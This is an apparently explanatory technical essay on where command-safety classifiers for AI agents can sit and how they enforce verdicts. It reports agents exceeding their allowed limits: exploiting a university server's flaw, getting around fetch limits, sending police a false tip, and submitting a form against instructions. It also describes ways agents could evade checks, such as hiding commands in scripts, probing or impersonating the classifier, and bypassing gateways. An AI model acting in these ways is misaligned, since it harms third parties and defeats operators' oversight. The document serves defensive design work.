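# Safety classifiers as sidecar services for multi-agent systems

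## Agents that run commands and the places a check can sit

A command-safety classifier labels a proposed command as safe or unsafe before a computer runs it. Engineers put these classifiers between AI agents and the machines the agents work on because agents can produce commands faster than people can read them. The classifier can be part of the agent's own program, or it can be a classifier service, a separate program that receives each command over a network connection and sends back a label. A classifier service can run as a sidecar, which runs alongside a single agent and starts and stops with it.

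### From text to command

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open or delete a file by itself. An agent is a language model inside ordinary software, called the harness, that lets it act in steps. The harness sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. If the model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and giving its inputs, the harness carries it out. For a shell tool, the input is a line of text such as `rm -rf build/*`. The harness passes that line to the shell (the operating system's program for running typed commands), adds whatever the command prints to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

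One of the tools may start another agent, called a sub-agent, to work on part of the larger task. The sub-agent has its own conversation with a model and often its own shell. It receives only the information the first agent passes on, so a user's warning at the start of the job may never reach the sub-agent that runs the risky command.

Before a command reaches the shell, it is only text, and the harness can drop it without harm. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence, or the model can correct it in the next reply, but once a command has run, a deleted file without a backup is gone, and a password that has left the machine is no longer secret. Small differences in the text matter too. The command above empties the folder `build`, but with a stray space before the asterisk it deletes that folder and nearly everything beside it. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft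 engineering blog, gives a similarly destructive database command, `DELETE FROM users WHERE created_at < NOW()`. It empties the table, because every existing account was created before the present moment, though it looks like a routine clear-out of old accounts.

This sort of harm can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took in tests and in everyday staff use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal.

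Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, and used it to copy files, including the script's own code. In that code it found an injection flaw, which let outside text run as a command. Claude used the flaw to run commands on the server and finished its calculations. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) dates the tip to July 18. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, according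 to Search Engine Journal, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

These cases support checking actions before they happen, since a review of transcripts found the tip ten weeks late. In a further test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A barrier outside the model might have caught that. But the cases also show how much a check could miss. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so a classifier with the same rules would have let the tip through. In the university case, the commands ran on the university's server, and Claude's side sent out only web traffic. A classifier that looks for dangerous commands on the agent's own machine might well find nothing wrong with that traffic.

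### Containers, pods and sidecars

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, argue that the check belongs outside the agent. Many existing defences put safety rules in the model's prompt or train the model to follow them. These defences depend on the same reasoning that an attacker can manipulate, for example by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). Tran and colleagues appeal to the end-to-end argument, an old principle of network design that recommends placing a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it correctly and completely. In this case the endpoint is the agent, and they argue that the function should move into the network because an agent that can be manipulated cannot be relied on to block its own leaks.

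"Outside" usually means in another container. A container is one or more programs that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine. It has its own files and can see only its own processes. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods. The containers in a pod run on the same machine and share one network address, so each can reach the others at `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. By default, they can't see each other's files or processes.

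A harness and a classifier service can communicate over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request has a method such as GET or POST, a path, headers and often a body. The response has a numeric status code and usually a body. To check a proposed command, the harness can send it in the body of a POST request and wait for the response.

Brendan Burns and David Oppenheimer of Google described the sidecar as a general pattern in *Design Patterns for Container-Based Distributed Systems* (2016). Their example was a web server that writes logs to disk and a second container that collects them and sends them to storage. Separate teams could build the two parts, and the same log collector could serve many kinds of application. If the collector crashed, the web server would keep running. When the sidecar is a safety classifier, this independence means that an agent can keep working unchecked after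 the classifier crashes. The operator therefore has to choose in advance whether commands should run when the classifier doesn't respond (fail open) or be blocked (fail closed).

Service meshes made the sidecar pattern common. Many companies build their applications from dozens or hundreds of small services that call one another over a network, and a service mesh is the infrastructure that manages those calls. Istio, which Google, IBM and Lyft introduced in 2017, is one of the best known. *MESHLIB* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) divides a mesh into two parts. The data plane consists of proxies, usually one in a sidecar beside each service, that carry all traffic to and from the services. The control plane is the central system that distributes policy and settings to the proxies.

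A proxy that can read the traffic can enforce rules based on what a request does. For example, a login service normally looks up accounts by username through a user-management service. An attacker who takes over the login service could use it to create a new account as a back door. Both requests go to the same machine and port, so a rule about addresses and ports can't allow one and block the other. A proxy that reads the HTTP method and path can, though it adds delay because the proxy and the application each have to parse the request. Similarly, a rule that only allows or forbids an agent's use of a shell is far too coarse, so a useful check has to read the command.

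An important difference between a classifier sidecar and a mesh proxy is how each receives what it checks. The network routes traffic through a mesh proxy, so the application needs no changes. A shell command starts as a process inside the agent's container rather than as network traffic, so a classifier in the next container can check it only if some other component holds the command back and sends over a copy.

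### Deciding and enforcing

That other component, the enforcement point, holds the command until the classifier service returns a verdict, then runs or refuses it. The verdict may be to allow the command, deny it, ask a person, or allow it in altered form. It takes effect only if the enforcement point applies it. If the enforcement point is a few lines of code in the harness, and the agent can edit the harness, even a well-guarded classifier protects very little.

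Writing the policy is a third job, alongside deciding and enforcing, and designers have divided the three in different ways. Tran and colleagues cite SANE, an earlier design for company networks, in which a central server made every access decision and the switches enforced them. In their own proposal for agents, a control plane writes and distributes the policy, and the sidecars make and enforce each decision, so central control does not require sending every command to a central server. They offer this reference design as a starting point for research.

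The standard for judging such arrangements comes from the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James P. Anderson wrote in 1972 for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices, and set three requirements for any implementation.

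The checking mechanism must run on every command, including commands from sub-agents and commands inside scripts. If an agent writes ten commands to a file and then runs the file, the classifier receives only a single, innocent-looking line. The mechanism must also be tamper-proof, so that the agent cannot change its rules, stop its process or forge its verdicts, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

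The requirement that a check be small enough to verify is the hardest for modern classifiers to meet. A short list of rules can meet it. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether a command is safe, cannot, because nobody can verify a model with billions of parameters by inspection. Its performance can only be measured, chiefly by the detection rate (the share of dangerous commands it stops) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless commands it stops). Tran and colleagues and mosiddi both respond by combining two kinds of check. In the design by Tran and colleagues, a router sends requests to a deterministic engine when fixed rules can settle them, and to a slower semantic engine when safety depends on context or purpose. mosiddi's toolkit combines pattern matching with a classifier of the command's intent. The enforcement point and the fixed rules can then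 stay small enough to verify, while the part that interprets meaning can still only be evaluated statistically.

### Four places for the classifier

An operator can put the classifier in any of four places.

| Place | Trust | Speed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | The agent's commands may be able to reach the classifier's files and process | A function call, with no network | Every agent's program needs each new version |
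| Sidecar | Separate files and processes, same network address | A short hop within one machine | One copy for each agent |
| Shared service, which many agents call over the network | Separate from the agents' containers, but it must know which agent is calling | A trip across the network, with possible queues | One service to update, whose failure affects every agent |
| Model provider's servers | Beyond the agent's reach, but the operator must trust the provider | No extra trip, since the model's output already comes from there | The provider does the work and sets the rules |

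The same software can often serve in more than one of these places. The policy engine in the toolkit that mosiddi describes is a Python library that can also run as a sidecar or behind a load balancer, which spreads requests over several copies. The engine is easy to move because each request carries its own context, so it stores nothing between requests. In the sidecar version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the agent and the toolkit run in separate containers in one pod and communicate over localhost.

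A check inside the process is better than advocates of moving it out sometimes suggest, because the harness is ordinary code and a prompt injection that misleads the model does not change that code. Tran and colleagues' objection applies fully to rules in the model's prompt but less to rules in the harness. The weakness is that the agent's shell commands run with the same permissions as the harness unless the harness confines them, so a command that gets past the check can edit the rule file or kill the process.

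MESHLIB, which Mostafaei and Van Liempd built, moves policy checks out of a mesh's proxies and into a library inside each service. It had the lowest delay of the meshes they compared, and that advantage may carry over to agents that run checks in-process. The security argument does not carry over, because MESHLIB works on the receiving side of a call, where the check protects the service that runs it, while a check inside an agent has to restrain the process that runs it. Their account of upkeep does apply to agents, because a library requires changes to every application, and operators who run old or third-party software often accept a slower proxy to avoid that.

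A sidecar removes the most direct route for tampering, because the agent's shell cannot access the classifier's files. But the two containers share a network address, so an agent with a shell can usually send requests to the classifier. Unless the classifier requires credentials that the agent lacks, the agent could submit variants of a forbidden command until one passes. A shared service has the same weakness if agents can reach it directly, but unlike a single sidecar, it receives commands from many agents at once. Cilium, the mesh on which MESHLIB builds, takes a middle position by running one shared proxy on each machine for all the pods there.

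The model provider can act on a tool call before anyone else, since the call passes through its servers before the harness receives it. However, the provider cannot see the machine where the command will run. It can read `bash deploy.sh` in the model's output, but it cannot tell what the script will do unless the file's contents have appeared in the conversation. In its own test environments, Anthropic controls both the model and the harness, so it can check a call from either position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

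Protection on the provider's side also depends on the provider switching it on. Anthropic reported that in the cybersecurity tests behind a set of incidents it disclosed in July 2026, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public releases. The models still had their safety training. An operator who relies on the provider alone can't control that choice, which is a reason to keep a second check closer to the shell, where the operator writes the rules.

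## How a command is held until the service has answered

A classifier's verdict can stop a command only if the enforcement point makes the command wait for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run an operator's script each time the model proposes a shell command. If Claude Code waits for the script to finish, the script can block the command. But Anthropic's documentation, *Hooks reference*, also describes a setting that runs the script in the background. The command then runs without waiting, so the script can only record what happened.

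Anderson's 1972 study required a check on every attempt. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, calls this requirement complete mediation, citing a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Four components can enforce it for an agent's commands, each with different requirements for the agent's software.

| Enforcement point | What it holds back | What the agent's software has to do |
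|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The tool call, after the harness has received it | Call the hook every time and apply the verdict |
| Proxy between model and harness | The model's reply, before the harness receives it | Send all its model traffic through the proxy |
| Tool gateway | The action, which only the gateway can carry out | Nothing, provided it has no other way to act |
| Operating system kernel | Each attempt to start a program, open a file or make a connection | Nothing |

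### A hook in the harness

A hook is a point in a program where the operator can attach extra code. In Claude Code, the relevant hook runs after the model produces a tool call and before the harness executes it. If the tool's name matches the operator's settings, the harness sends the details of the call to a web address in a POST request and waits for a response, by default for up to ten minutes. If the response contains a denial, Claude Code drops the call and gives the model the reason. The example in Anthropic's documentation uses an address on `localhost`, so a classifier in a sidecar could receive these requests without any change to Claude Code.

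Research systems use much the same arrangement. *AgentGuard* (2026) adds about ten lines of code to an existing agent. This code forwards each tool call to a policy server and permits or refuses the call according to the server's answer. *KAIJU* (2026) places a gate before every tool execution. The gate sends the tool's name, parameters and the caller's identity to an endpoint, which returns allow or deny.

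A hook is harness code, so it runs whether or not the model follows its instructions, but it is reliable only if the harness stays as the operator set it up. Claude Code reads hooks from several settings files, including one in the project folder where the agent works. An administrator can instead deliver hooks through centrally managed settings, and the switch that turns off ordinary hooks does not affect managed ones. This helps only if the agent's commands cannot overwrite the managed settings or the program that reads them.

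The operator also has to cover every tool that can start a shell. Claude Code can run shell commands through its main shell tool, Bash, and through another tool called Monitor. From version 2.1.314 onwards, a hook attached only to Bash also covers Monitor's commands, but in older versions it doesn't. The same hooks fire for sub-agents' tool calls. An optional filter limits a hook to certain commands, but Anthropic calls it "best-effort" and recommends Claude Code's permission system for firm rules. An operator with a classifier service can leave the filter out and send every shell command to the service. By default, however, a command still runs if the hook fails.

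Even a hook that never fails receives only the tool call, so it can miss commands inside scripts. If an agent writes `rm -rf data` into `cleanup.sh`, the hook later receives only `bash cleanup.sh`. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before committing a change, and had a model produce three violations of each. One was a direct tool call, one moved the forbidden step into a script, and one hid it in another file behind an innocent-looking command.

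Three checks that work on tool calls (an LLM judge, text patterns like those used in Claude Code hooks, and a system that tracks where data came from) detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations, and their scores fell almost to zero on the buried ones. A hook could do better by opening the script and sending its contents to the classifier. But a script can download more code or call other scripts, and its contents can change between the check and the run.

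### A proxy between the harness and the model

A proxy catches the tool call one step earlier. The harness sends its request to the proxy, which forwards it to the model, reads the reply and removes any tool call that the classifier rejects. The harness never receives the rejected call, so it can't run it. If the model streams its reply, the proxy must hold the pieces of each tool call until the call is complete.

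With a proxy, the harness needs only a new address for the model, which suits operators who can't or don't want to change an agent's code. Etikala (2026) takes this approach in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, using a toolkit that checks a model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's *agent middleware* guide describes a version that runs inside the agent's process. When a reply fails the check, the middleware replaces it with a message that contains no tool calls, and the agent's loop ends.

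Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built a proxy called AgentWarden and tested it mainly with OpenClaw. AgentWarden first checks each tool call against fixed rules, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. The rules block some tools outright, including the shell and the tools that start sub-agents, and look for dangerous arguments such as paths to SSH keys. A call that passes the rules goes to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Sidik and Rokach fine-tuned on 273 labelled examples. This second check takes about 800 milliseconds. Calls to a few tools that they consider safe, such as the one for reading files, skip the model.

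In a run of 500 tasks, 100 of them adversarial, the proxy intercepted 447 tool calls and blocked 26.2%. It blocked all 70 attempts to use the shell, but only because the rules forbid that tool entirely. It blocked harmless shell commands along with dangerous ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not classify any of them. The result shows that a proxy can reliably hold a call back, but it does not measure how well this one would separate safe commands from unsafe ones. Of the 100 adversarial tasks, the proxy stopped 38 and the agent's own model refused 54. Sidik and Rokach describe the remaining eight as benign attempts that passed.

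The proxy did much worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with email, banking and other tools meet injected instructions. The success rate of 949 attacks fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks hide in tool output, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. This is only part of the explanation, because the injected text causes harm by getting the agent to make a harmful call. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, recorded such calls on the benchmark's banking tasks, including payments to the attacker and password changes. Similar calls would also go through AgentWarden's proxy, but a payment to an attacker has the same form as any other payment.

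A proxy has one advantage over a simple hook. The harness sends the conversation with each request, so if the model wrote `cleanup.sh` earlier in the session, the proxy has already handled its contents. But the proxy cannot follow the script once it runs, and it misses scripts that were on the machine before the session began. It must also recognise each way a model can write a tool call, such as the XML (a text format with labelled tags) used by one model that Sidik and Rokach tried. A harness or sub-agent can also bypass the proxy by reaching a model through another route, unless a network rule blocks that route.

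### A gateway that alone can act

A tool gateway receives an agent's request for an action and carries it out. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared an MCP gateway with written instructions to the model. Uppala collected 507 tools, gave each a label such as payments or analytics, and gave each agent a role that allowed only certain labels. The 200 test tasks tempted agents to go outside their roles. In one, an analytics agent got a message from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and wanted a $5,000 refund processed at once.

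The figures below are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Prompt listing the allowed tools | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the gateway's design. It leaves forbidden tools off the list the model receives, then checks each call in case the model names a tool that was not on the list. The other figures may be higher than an operator would see in practice, because the experiment forced the model to pick a tool for every task. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that their allowed tools could not satisfy and let them decline. With only a prompt restraining them, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases, compared with 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts seem to restrain some models well and others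 badly, and Uppala found no reliable way to predict which from a model's general ability. The gateway's own processing took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

Filtering by tool name doesn't help much with a shell, since an agent allowed to use the shell can run any command. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, makes a similar point about a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running. A call that sets the number to three may be routine, but the same call with zero takes the service down. The paper's gateway therefore sends both the tool and its arguments to a policy engine, and it can suspend a call until a person approves it. The approval expires after a time and is tied to a hash (a digital fingerprint) of that exact call, so the agent cannot use it to carry out a different action.

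Holding a command works only if the agent has no other way to act. Kodathala tested an external gateway with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Kodathala's own gateway also returns only allow or deny by default and leaves execution to the agent's software. In that mode it depends on that software as much as a hook does, though an optional setting makes the gateway forward permitted calls itself.

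Kodathala offers three ways to close the gap. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if the built-in tools are still on. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway and gives it no access to the host machine's files. The strongest keeps all credentials on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it can't log in to anything.

Podala Narasimha's design combines network rules with credentials. The agent's pod can reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network names. The servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for changing anything. Generated code runs in a separate sandbox, which the agent obtains through the gateway and which has no credentials or outside network access. As a backstop, Kubernetes itself rejects certain changes even if the agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway.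 The design is a proposal without measurements, and data can still leave in the agent's requests to the model.

With this arrangement, the gateway controls whether `cleanup.sh` starts but does not check the script's child processes. The sandbox limits the damage they can do. The gateway has more control over effects inside another service, because the request to that service passes through it. Even so, Kodathala notes that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to a result nobody wanted.

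### The kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program needs it to start another program, open a file or connect to a network, so a check in the kernel applies to scripts, child processes and compiled programs. When `cleanup.sh` tries to delete a file, the kernel receives the deletion request, whatever the script is called.

ActPlane, a system by Zheng and colleagues, uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can later add rules for itself and its sub-agents, but it cannot weaken the ones it inherited. A rule can either block an operation before it happens or kill the responsible process afterward, so only a blocking rule holds a command back.

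ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations that Zheng and colleagues used to test the checks on tool calls. Many of the misses came from rules that were too narrow. After one round of revision, the figure rose to 94.7%, but the revision used evidence from the cases that ActPlane had missed. ActPlane also mishandled 18 of the 76 harmless test cases, compared with 24 to 28 for the other checks.

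The kernel normally reports a refusal as a bare error code. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detections when ActPlane added an explanation, such as an instruction to run the tests first, but after only 31.4% when they removed the explanations.

Their safety test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that include stealing credentials and wiping system settings. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. With it, the kernel stopped 78 of the 106 before the harm was complete. The other 28 got through for three reasons:

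- In some, the harm was a chat message, which leaves nothing for the kernel to match.
- In others, the agent wrote harmful content into a file. ActPlane checks which file a program writes to, but not what it writes.
- In the rest, the effect took place inside another service, for example as a file upload or a change to a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule, but the agent reached the same result by a path that the rule did not cover.

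The test conditions favoured ActPlane. Before each task, a model read the task's description and wrote rules for that task alone. In this benchmark, the description asks for something that requires an unsafe action, so the model had advance notice. An operator who uses one set of rules for all tasks would not have that notice, and anyone whose agent opens a web page with a hidden instruction halfway through a task would not have it either. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

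ActPlane's checks are fast because they run entirely inside the kernel, without an HTTP request to a classifier service. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session. But the kernel can apply only rules written beforehand, so it can't replace a classifier that evaluates a new command in context. The two can work together, with a hook or gateway waiting for the classifier's verdict and the kernel enforcing a small number of firm rules beneath it.

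### What a separate container adds

A separate container keeps the classifier's memory, files and processes out of reach of the agent's shell, whichever enforcement point calls it. A security vendor has described an agent that stopped an enforcement process it could reach. A separate container keeps the agent from stopping the classifier directly, but it doesn't protect a hook that remains in the harness.

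The separation between agent and sidecar has gaps. If the agent holds a Kubernetes credential that lets it run commands in other containers, it can open a shell inside the sidecar. Podala Narasimha's design withholds that permission. Containers on one machine also normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a program escape its container and reach the others. Tools such as gVisor reduce this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's own kernel. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%. gVisor may also interfere with kernel enforcement, because a monitor in the machine's kernel doesn't receive system calls that gVisor answers itself.

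A sidecar shares a network address with the agent, so if the classifier crashes, a process in the agent's container could start its own server on the vacant port and return "allow" to every request. The enforcement point can guard against this by requiring the service to prove its identity, for example with a certificate whose private key stays in the sidecar.

Because the sidecar and the agent share an address, Kubernetes usually applies network rules to their whole pod, so a rule that lets the sidecar reach GitHub also lets the agent reach it. If a gateway runs in a separate pod instead, the operator can let the gateway reach GitHub and block the agent.

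### Credentials that only the sidecar holds

A sidecar can still force a check if it holds something the agent needs. Maiti describes such a sidecar for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit there had found 12 API keys, which programs use to log in to other services, in one agent's shell start-up file. Another agent kept its credentials in a file that any process on its machine could read.

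In Maiti's design, the agent's container has no keys. To use the Anthropic API, the agent sends its request to a port on `localhost`. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and passes back the response. It also holds the keys for GitHub and other services. It limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how large they can be.

These limits are simpler than a command-safety classifier, but a classifier in the same position would have a strong advantage over one that runs only when the harness calls it. If the agent skips an ordinary classifier sidecar, the command still runs, whereas GitHub rejects any request that skips a sidecar holding the GitHub key. The check no longer depends on the harness to enforce it, and it works even though both containers can reach GitHub over the network. It also covers some of the cases that ActPlane missed, since a file upload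 or a database change usually needs a login. However, the classifier would have to judge the outgoing request instead of the shell command that produced it.

A compromised agent can still use the keys through the sidecar for anything the sidecar permits, so the sidecar's rules must be narrow enough to refuse harmful requests. The operator also has to find every key, because one forgotten copy in a start-up file lets the agent bypass the check. Many destructive commands, such as `rm -rf data` run on the agent's own working files, need no key at all. For these, the operator still needs a dependable hook, a gateway that runs the shell, or a rule in the kernel.

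## What the agent sends and what the service returns

Once an enforcement point has held a command back, it must describe the command well enough for the classifier service to judge it. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests and to keep the reports in the folder `build` for now. The agent starts a sub-agent to rerun the tests but doesn't pass on the warning, and the sub-agent proposes to clear out old files with `rm -rf build/`. The enforcement point could send this request:

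```json
{
  "request_id": "7f3a-0412",
  "command": "rm -rf build/",
  "cwd": "/work/shop",
  "agent_id": "tester-2",
  "parent_agent_id": "lead-1",
  "user_task": "Fix the failing tests. Keep the reports in build/ until I've copied them."
}
```

The service could reply:

```json
{
  "request_id": "7f3a-0412",
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "The user wants to keep the reports in build/. Rerun the tests without deleting it.",
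  "rule": "user-stated-limit",
  "policy_version": "2026-12-01.3"
}
```

Both messages are illustrations, and real services use other field names. The request includes the working directory (`cwd`) because `build/` means a different folder depending on where the shell is, and a service in another container can't look that up. The two agent names let the service apply different rules to different agents and let a person see where the command came from. The request number matches each reply to its command when several sub-agents are waiting at once. The verdict in this case depends on the user's task, because without it the deletion looks like an ordinary clean-up.

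The harness passes the reason to the model, which can then choose another step. The rule and the policy version are for the operator. If someone complains about a blocked command, the operator can find the rule responsible and test the command again under the same version.

### Interfaces in use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's HTTP hook sends the command, the working directory, a tool call ID and a session ID. For a sub-agent, it adds the agent's ID and type, but no field identifies the parent agent. The request also leaves out the user's task. It includes the path to a file that holds the conversation, but a service in another container can't open that file unless the containers share the folder.

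An operator can fill this gap with a second hook, which sends the text of each new prompt to the service under the same session number. The service then has to store the prompts. It can't assume a person wrote them, because the hook also fires for scheduled tasks, reports from background sub-agents and messages from other sessions.

sh-guard is a command checker that can run as a server in Docker, a common tool for running containers. In its example, the server listens on port 8080 and the agent finds it through a variable called `SH_GUARD_URL`. The checker has its own network name there, so it is a separate service rather than a sidecar that shares the agent's address.

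The code examples from sh-guard pass in only the text of the command. The result contains a risk score from 0 to 100, a level, a reason, a list of risk factors, and codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Printing the file `.env`, which often holds passwords, scores 5, while sending its contents to an outside server scores 90. The enforcement point has to turn the score into a verdict, and several of the examples block at 75. The top band of scores includes recursive deletions, so `rm -rf build/` would probably score in that band whether or not the user wanted the folder deleted.

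SafeAI's *Proxy / Sidecar / Gateway* describes a third interface, which receives the tool's name and input, the agent's name and a session number. All three interfaces accept the command and can return a reason, but their other fields differ.

| Field in the example | Claude Code hook | SafeAI | sh-guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Yes | No | No |
| Agent | Yes, for sub-agents | Yes | No |
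| Parent agent | No | No | No |
| User's task | No | No | No |
| Request number | Yes | No | No |
| Rule behind the verdict | No | Yes, for a refusal | Risk factors |
| Policy version | No | No | No |

None of them would produce the denial in the example without extra work, since none has a field for the user's task.

### How much context to send

A classifier that sees only the command can't distinguish a planned clean-up from a mistake. Sending the whole conversation exposes the classifier to files and web pages that may carry a prompt injection, and to the agent's own arguments for running the command.

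Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives only part of the transcript. In auto mode, this model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of the calls and all tool output. The classifier therefore never receives an agent's claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion. Removing the tool output usually does little harm. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked for the transfer.

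As with a proxy, the earlier tool calls include the text of any script the agent wrote, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge that text when the agent runs the script. The main drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

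Anthropic compared this choice with two others, using real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Adding the agent's prose and the tool output made the classifier worse. When it received only the tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. The test set had only 52 cases and Anthropic gives no scores for the alternatives, so this is modest evidence for the exact mix, though it fits the reasoning behind it.

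Claude Code now also sends the classifier facts that it collects itself. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code runs `git status` before a command such as `rm -rf` that would discard uncommitted work, and reports to the classifier whether such work exists. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes added context of this kind as the main change made after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier. The miss rate on those synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The check might not protect the reports in the example, because projects usually configure Git to ignore their build folders, and `git status` normally omits ignored files.

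If a user says "don't push", Claude Code's auto mode treats that as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the instruction. The classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check, but Claude Code can remove it when shortening a long conversation. A service that stores the user's instructions separately avoids this loss.

One unsolved problem is that the agent's side supplies the context. Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker may manipulate it to get a forbidden action approved. How easily this happens depends on whether the harness or the model writes each field. The harness copies the command, the directory and the user's message, so a misled model can't falsify them while the harness is intact. But the model writes the instructions for its sub-agents, and inside a sub-agent the parent's instruction replaces the user's message. If the parent wrote "clear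 build/ and rerun the tests", a service that accepted this as the user's task would treat the deletion as fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the instruction when the parent delegates the task.

A service can gather some facts without the agent's help, for instance through read-only access to the project folder, but it still depends on the harness for the user's messages. As the service gets more context, more secrets end up in its records, and SafeAI's sample settings turn on logging of all inputs and outputs.

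### Between the check and the run

A verdict applies to one command in one situation. Suppose the service allows `rm -rf build/` because the folder contains only generated files, but another sub-agent saves a report there before the command runs. The verdict is now wrong, even though the command hasn't changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Changes to the command itself are the easier part. The enforcement point can compute a hash of the command, directory, agent and request number, and run only a command whose hash matches the one in the reply. Podala Narasimha's gateway ties human approvals to a call in a similar way. Auto mode follows the same principle in several places:

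- If the user switches to another permission mode during a check, Claude Code discards a verdict that the new mode would not have requested.
- If a hook changes a command after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the changed version. Claude can then submit that version for review, and any further change by the hook has no effect.
- If a command such as `rm -rf "$DIR"` contains a variable whose value the classifier can't find, the classifier blocks it until the user names the exact path or Claude writes it out.

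A similar risk applies to an operator's own classifier. Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, so the service may approve the original command while another hook rewrites it. The simplest precaution is to let only the classifier's hook rewrite commands.

A hash of the command does not cover the contents of the folder. The enforcement point could send a fingerprint of the file list and compare it again just before the command runs, which makes an unnoticed change less likely. To rule one out, the operator has to stop other agents from writing to the folder in the meantime, or give each sub-agent its own copy.

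Waiting for a person makes the gap much longer. In unattended runs, a hook can return `defer`, which ends the run and leaves the tool call pending for up to 30 days by default. When the run resumes, Claude Code sends the same call to the hook again, so the service can judge it under the current circumstances.

Caching, which means reusing an old verdict to save time, is safe only if everything the verdict depended on is unchanged. If a fixed rule forbids `rm -rf /` to everyone, the verdict depends only on the command and the policy version. The verdict on `rm -rf build/` also depends on the directory the command runs in, the user's instructions and the files in the folder, a combination that rarely repeats. Caching therefore helps most with commands that fixed rules can settle, which are already quick to check, and least with those that need a slow LLM judge.

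Cached approvals can also be applied to actions the user never approved. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had missed, it found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent, for example by treating approval of one action as approval of a similar one. A cache that stores too little of the context would repeat that mistake automatically. Reusing a verdict is safer when a reply is lost. If the enforcement point resends the request under the same number moments later, the service can return the stored verdict because it is still the same attempt.

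### Proof of identity on both sides

Without proof of identity on both sides, an agent could probe the classifier with its own requests or answer in the classifier's place. Claude Code's HTTP hooks let the operator add a secret token to each request, which identifies the enforcement point to the service, and limit hooks to approved addresses. The token comes from an environment variable, so the operator has to make sure the agent's shell does not inherit it. Neither measure verifies the identity of the service, because an address such as `localhost:8080` names only a port, and whatever process is listening there receives the token along with the command.

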